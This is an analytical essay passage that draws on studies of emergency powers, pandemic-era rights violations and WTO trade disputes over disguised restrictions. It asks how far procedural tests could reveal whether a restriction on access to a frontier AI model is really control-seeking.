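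## How procedural tests have performed for emergency powers and trade barriers

Nobody has confirmed that a restriction on a frontier model was control-seeking, so observers can't test the seven procedural features against a known case. Governments have a much longer record of restricting people in the name of safety. They declare emergencies to deal with uprisings and epidemics, and they ban imports to keep out disease, but some use these measures to bypass their parliaments or protect local producers.

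Researchers who study emergencies can see what happened to a country afterwards, but usually no court has ruled on why its leader declared the emergency. In trade disputes, adjudicators do decide whether a safety reason disguised something else, but later events don't prove them right or wrong.

### Emergencies and the decline of democracy

A state of emergency temporarily lifts some of the usual limits on a government's power. About 90% of the world's constitutions provide for one, according to *State of Emergency* (2024), a comparison of those provisions. Declaring an emergency resembles narrowing access to a model, because a leader might do it either to respond to a real danger or to escape constraints.

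Lührmann and Rooney (2020), in *Autocratization by Decree*, studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 75% more likely to erode while under a state of emergency. They had explained their method in a Good Authority article about an earlier version of the study, *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019). They measured democracy with data from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that collects assessments from more than 3,000 country experts, and found 54 cases in which a democracy had eroded substantially or broken down. They combined the V-Dem data with two datasets on declared emergencies and controlled for other influences, such as economic development and inequality. When an emergency coincided with a serious decline, the democracy collapsed in 86% of cases.

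They think emergencies help aspiring autocrats by giving them both extra powers and a respectable argument for having them. Their example is Turkey, where President Erdoğan declared an emergency after a failed coup in 2016. His government jailed more than 40,000 people it accused of plotting, dismissed more than 140,000 from their jobs and closed 1,500 civil groups.

A 75% increase in the risk of democratic erosion does little to identify which emergencies will end badly. Suppose, with invented base rates, that 100 of 1,000 country-years in democracies fall under an emergency, and that democracy erodes in 2% of the ordinary years. With a 75% increase, it erodes in 3.5% of the emergency years. An emergency is then about 1.65 times as common in years of erosion as in other years. That likelihood ratio is higher than the 1.12 in the earlier illustration of narrow access to a dangerous model,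 but 96 or 97 of every 100 emergency years would still pass without erosion.

The severity of the threat also confounds this result. An armed uprising can push a government into declaring an emergency and also damage democracy directly. Controlling for development and inequality doesn't remove that problem, because neither measures how serious the threat was. The study's first edition, *When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019), described emergencies as a possible symptom of a seriously ill democracy, which they might also make worse. It put the increase at 59%, compared with 75% in the later edition, which suggests that the estimate depends noticeably on how the researchers did the analysis.

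The study compares countries with and without an emergency, so it tests whether the restriction itself is a warning sign and provides little evidence about procedure. It also covers only declared emergencies. The Israel Democracy Institute describes how India's president, acting for the Modi government, issued so many orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. A count of declared emergencies would leave out such cases, much as a count of announced AI restrictions leaves out models that a company never mentions.

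### The pandemic as a shared danger

Covid-19 allowed something closer to a controlled comparison, because the same virus threatened nearly every country within a few months, but only about half of all states declared an emergency in the first half of 2020. The V-Dem Institute's *Pandemic Backsliding* project recorded how governments behaved, whether or not they had declared one.

*Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) took its standards mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that 173 states have ratified. The treaty lets a government suspend some rights when an emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires and without discrimination. The paper did not count ordinary lockdowns, school closures or postponed elections as violations, so a government could impose strict measures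 and still have no recorded violations.

Research assistants scored 144 countries on 15 indicators and recorded a justification and sources for each score. The researchers grouped the indicators into seven types of violation and combined these into an index from 0 to 1. Five of the seven types correspond roughly to procedural features of AI restrictions. The table shows how many countries committed each type between March and December 2020. The last column assumes, for illustration, that three of the 144 governments (about 2%) were using the pandemic to gain power and that all three committed every type of violation.

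| Violation | Closest procedural feature | Countries | Highest share of violators who were seeking power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major restrictions on the media | Disclosure | 90 | 3% |
| No time limit on emergency measures | End condition or review date | 51 | 6% |
| Official disinformation about the virus | Disclosure | 39 | 8% |
| Severe limits on the legislature | Appeal or outside review | 29 | 10% |
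| Discriminatory measures | Equal treatment | 24 | 13% |
| Breach of rights that no emergency can suspend | None | 11 | 27% |
| Widespread abusive enforcement | None | 6 | 50% |

The true number of governments seeking power was surely higher than three, since many of the 144 were already autocracies. The order of the rows therefore matters more than the percentages. Missing time limits were so common, in democracies as well as autocracies, that they could be only weak evidence about any one government. Breaches of absolute rights, such as the right not to be tortured, could be much stronger evidence, but they are serious abuses in themselves, and an observer who waits for them gets no early warning.

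No two types of violation had a correlation above 0.30, which Edgell and her co-authors read as a sign that governments broke the standards in diverse ways. This helps an observer, because two violations by one government are less likely to be the same fact counted twice. But if a hidden desire for power had caused most of the violations, we would expect them to occur together more often. Weak administration, panic and habit probably explain many of them.

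Only 14 countries had no violations in 2020, and the average score on the index was 0.20. Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues (2021), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, followed the same countries until June 2021. At each country's worst point, 13 had no violations, 30 had minor ones, 57 had moderate ones and 44 had major ones. Of those 44, 30 were not democracies. The average score fell from 0.24 in the spring of 2020 to 0.18 a year later, and the number of countries without violations rose from 17 to 34. Many governments therefore seem to have corrected early mistakes, which supports excusing some poor procedure in the first weeks of an emergency.

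### Whether the danger explained the violations

The pandemic data also made it possible to test whether stricter behaviour went with greater danger, which observers of AI would like to test too. If governments broke the standards because the virus forced them to, violations should have followed high death rates. Edgell and her co-authors found that a country's reported deaths in one quarter were not significantly associated with its overall score in the next.

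They also asked whether violations saved lives. After controlling for health spending, the age of the population, the level of democracy before the pandemic and several other factors, they found no significant relationship between the index and reported deaths (p = 0.524). Abusive enforcement was associated with more deaths. Media restrictions were associated with fewer reported deaths, but the researchers suspected that governments that controlled the press were hiding some deaths.

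They called these results suggestive because the data were observational and covered less than a year. The results weaken the claim that the violations were necessary, but a frightened government can sincerely adopt a measure that doesn't work. An unnecessary restriction on an AI model could also come from sincere fear.

### Whether violators went on to dismantle democracy

In 2020 the V-Dem Institute rated the risk that each country's pandemic measures would damage its democracy, using nine indicators of how the government had responded. One severe violation was enough for a high-risk rating. The institute rated 48 countries high-risk and 34 medium-risk.

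The feared decline in democracy mostly did not happen. According to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, a review of later assessments, the pandemic caused no further turn towards autocracy in 2020 and had only a limited effect in 2021, mainly by worsening existing weaknesses. Kolvani and her co-authors also wrote that the worst fears had not come true, though they warned about emergency measures that still had no time limit. The biggest declines of 2021 on another democracy index were in Afghanistan, Myanmar and Tunisia, and *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* notes that none was related to Covid. Many of the 48 alarms were therefore probably false, although worldwide averages can't show what happened in each country.

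The rating rule made false alarms likely. If each sincere government had a 5% chance of failing each of nine independent indicators, about 37% of them would fail at least one and get the highest risk rating. If the same were true of the seven procedural features, an observer of AI who raised the alarm over any single failure would accuse about 30% of sincere restrictors.

In one small case, postponed elections, an end date did distinguish between governments. From January to August 2020, no democracy postponed an election without agreeing on a new date. The worrying cases, according to *Democratic health in the corona pandemic*, were Ethiopia, which was partly democratic, and two autocracies. But observers already knew what kind of governments these were, so they learned little from the missing dates.

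Most of the recorded abuses took place in countries that were already authoritarian at the end of 2019, so a government's conduct before the pandemic predicted abuse better than the form of its emergency measures did. For AI companies, the equivalent evidence would be whether a company that restricts access had accepted outside limits when it wasn't claiming an emergency. That record is harder to fake at short notice than a policy document, although most frontier developers have only a few years of conduct to examine.

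### Formal notice and binding courts

Sceptics of procedural tests predict that people who impose restrictions in bad faith will copy whatever looks good. *Derogations, Democratic Backsliding, and International Human Rights During the COVID-19 Pandemic* bears closely on this prediction. A derogation is a state's formal suspension of a treaty obligation, and the covenant requires the state to notify the UN of it. Any government can easily take this procedural step.

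The study found that derogations helped to restrain abuse in states whose governments were not already weakening democracy. In states that were backsliding in this way, derogations did not always protect people from abuse. An observer who saw only the notice would therefore have overestimated some governments, as the sceptics would expect. The notice was still informative about the other states, where it went with less abuse.

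Courts that could overrule a government reversed improper actions as well as identifying them. In March 2020 the prime minister of Lesotho declared an emergency and dissolved parliament. The High Court ruled the dissolution illegal in April, parliament resumed, and the country's score for violations fell from 0.4 to 0.1. In Malawi, judges struck down a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature. Neither court needed proof that the leader wanted to stay in power. The Lesotho ruling came within about a month, so binding review can keep pace with an emergency if the reviewing body already exists.

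El Salvador shows how such a check can fail. Courts ruled against President Bukele three times over arbitrary arrests and detentions, and he defied them. In May 2021 he orchestrated a purge of those judges, which was much stronger evidence of control-seeking than the original lack of safeguards.

Review also has drawbacks. *COVID‐19 and democratic resilience* points out that some courts made governments withdraw useful measures against the virus, including quarantine and testing rules. A government can usually pass a better rule after such a mistake, but nobody can recall published weights, so an AI appeals body would need to start with decisions about supervised access.

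### The trade rule against disguised restrictions

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has an agreement on measures that protect people, animals and plants from disease. It lets each member country choose its own level of protection, even a very cautious one. In return, the country has to base its measures on a risk assessment and can't restrict trade more than its chosen level of protection requires.

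The agreement also has a rule against governments using health as an excuse to help their own producers. A country breaks it if it applies different levels of protection to comparable situations, the differences are arbitrary or unjustifiable, and they result in discrimination or "a disguised restriction on international trade". Adjudicators can infer a disguised restriction from the measure itself and how the government adopted it, even if the government doesn't admit its motive.

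The WTO Appellate Body, which heard appeals from dispute panels, reviewed an Australian import ban in *Australia – Measures Affecting Importation of Salmon* (1998). In 1975 Australia had banned salmon imports unless the fish were treated to prevent disease. In practice, this let in heat-treated products but not fresh, chilled or frozen salmon for shops. Canada asked for access. In 1995 Australian officials drafted a risk analysis that recommended admitting wild, ocean-caught Pacific salmon on certain conditions. The final version, in December 1996, recommended keeping the ban, and Australia kept it.

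Canada argued that Australia was much less strict about other fish than about salmon. Australia allowed imports of live ornamental fish and whole frozen herring for bait, and both could carry some of the same diseases as salmon. Australia objected that a fair comparison had to cover every disease of concern and its biological and economic consequences. The Appellate Body disagreed and held that one shared disease of concern made the imports comparable. It also accepted the panel's finding that the bait herring and ornamental fish presented at least as high a risk as the salmon.

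The panel had then listed three "warning signals" and three additional factors, and weighed them together. The Appellate Body reviewed all six.

| Consideration | What the panel saw | Appellate Body's view |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary difference in protection | Strictness towards salmon, leniency towards fish at least as risky | Valid, as a signal and not as proof |
| Size of the difference | A total ban beside nearly free entry | Valid as a separate signal |
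| No proper risk assessment | Serious gaps in the 1996 report | Valid, and a strong indication of disguise |
| Discrimination between products | Different treatment of salmon and other fish | Invalid, because it repeated the arbitrary difference |
| Unexplained reversal | Conditional entry in the 1995 draft, a ban in the 1996 report | Valid in combination with other factors |
| Internal controls | Doubts about whether Australia restricted the movement of salmon at home | Valid, but with little weight |

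The panel suspected that pressure from the domestic salmon industry had led to the reversal, but accepted that the reversal alone did not prove a disguised restriction. The Appellate Body dropped the repeated factor, which sensibly avoided counting the same evidence twice, and found that the other five together still justified the conclusion. It is more debatable whether the size of a difference is separate from its arbitrariness, since both come, as Australia argued, from the same decision to treat the fish differently.

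Australia's own statements also counted against it. It had said it wanted a "very conservative" level of protection but was not demanding zero risk. The Appellate Body observed that a total ban reflects a zero-risk standard. A reviewer can make this comparison without judging how much risk is tolerable, because the restrictor sets the standard. However, the Appellate Body overturned the panel's separate finding that the ban was stricter than necessary, because the panel had examined the heat-treatment requirement instead of the ban.

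The dispute continued after Australia lost. In 2000 Canada settled and dropped its plan for a 100% tariff on some Australian products, after Australia's federal government promised to keep seeking compliance from the state of Tasmania.

### Measures that survived the charge

The idea of warning signals came from the dispute over Europe's ban on meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. In the WTO's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)*, issued earlier in 1998, the Appellate Body treated arbitrary differences in levels of protection as a possible warning that a measure was a disguised restriction on trade. But it rejected the panel's finding that the European ban resulted in discrimination or a disguised restriction. The Europeans still lost because they had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment, according to teaching notes from the Jean Monnet Center (2006)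 at New York University. So the adjudicators could require better evidence from a government without finding that it had acted in bad faith.

An American ban on shrimp imports survived a trade challenge only after the government fixed its procedures. The United States required shrimp boats to use devices that let sea turtles escape, and it barred shrimp from countries it had not certified as protecting turtles comparably. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In October 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted protecting turtles as a legitimate purpose but ruled that American officials had applied the ban arbitrarily and unjustifiably. The officials gave applicant countries no formal hearing, no written reasons for a refusal and no appeal. They had also negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas without making a comparable effort elsewhere, and had given some countries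 three years to adapt and others four months.

The United States kept the ban but changed how it decided on certificates, accepted other methods that protected turtles equally well, and tried to negotiate with the countries it had neglected. Malaysia challenged the revised measure, which the Appellate Body upheld in 2001.

The government went from losing to winning by changing its procedure, while keeping the same purpose and basic restriction. That is encouraging for using procedure to make restrictions fairer, but less so for using it to infer motives. A government that wanted to protect its own shrimp fleet could have made the same changes, and the ban would still have kept out some foreign competitors. The ruling established that exporters were now treated fairly, whatever the government had originally wanted.

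Nobody can tell from these cases how often a disguised restriction passes the test or an honestly motivated one fails. To calculate those error rates, researchers would need to know the true motive in many disputes from evidence that the adjudicators hadn't used, such as private messages between ministers and industry. Complaining governments also choose which measures to contest, so the cases are not a representative sample of trade barriers.

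### What transfers to frontier AI

Several of the methods would work on AI restrictions with little change. An observer could follow the salmon ruling and compare models that share one dangerous capability, even if they differ in others. If two models can both find and exploit software flaws, the observer can ask why a restrictor treats them differently without first ranking every danger they present. The observer would still need to show that the less restricted model is at least as risky, which is the kind of finding that decided the salmon case. The published tests of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were too small to establish that.

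Observers can also hold whoever restricts access to the level of caution they have stated. A developer that publishes a threshold and then restricts a model that falls well below it is in a position like Australia's. Anthropic did this when it limited biology questions in June 2026, but it explained why. Australia did not explain its sharp change of conclusion between 1995 and 1996, and the panel objected to the lack of explanation rather than to the change.

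Documents are harder to get from AI companies. Canada could show the panel that Australia had reversed its position on salmon only because Australia had produced both a draft and a final report. Independent scientists also advised the panel on the diseases. An AI company can reverse an internal recommendation without anyone outside knowing that it existed, and a customer who is refused access usually can't make the developer explain itself to a body like the panel.

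Lührmann and Rooney had 54 episodes of democratic erosion to study, but the public record contains only eight restrictions by AI developers that are documented well enough to compare. If 2% of AI restrictions were control-seeking, researchers would need about 2,700 restrictions to find 54 control-seeking ones. The pandemic researchers got around a similar shortage by studying 144 governments that faced the same threat at the same time. A single dangerous AI capability couldn't provide a comparison that large, because only a handful of companies build frontier models.

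AI also lacks an agreed measure of outcomes. V-Dem's experts rate elections, courts and the press every year, so researchers can see whether a country declined. Nobody produces a comparable rating of whether a developer has gained power over others. Observers could begin by recording a few facts about each restriction at fixed intervals, such as whether it is still in force, whether the danger has passed, who has gained access and whether the restrictor has weakened any check on itself. Edgell and her co-authors collected their data this way, giving sources and reasons for each judgement so others can recheck their scores.

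Even that record would share a weakness with the emergency studies. Some warning signs are part of the outcome they are supposed to predict. A government that suspends its parliament has committed a violation and has also become less democratic, so the two will go together in any data set. Similarly, a company that refuses outside review while keeping a capability to itself already has some of the unaccountable power that observers fear. A study that counted the refusal as both a warning sign and an outcome would make the sign look more accurate than it is. Researchers can reduce the problem by recording procedures when a restriction begins and judging the outcome later from different facts, such as whether the company used the capability against competitors or critics.
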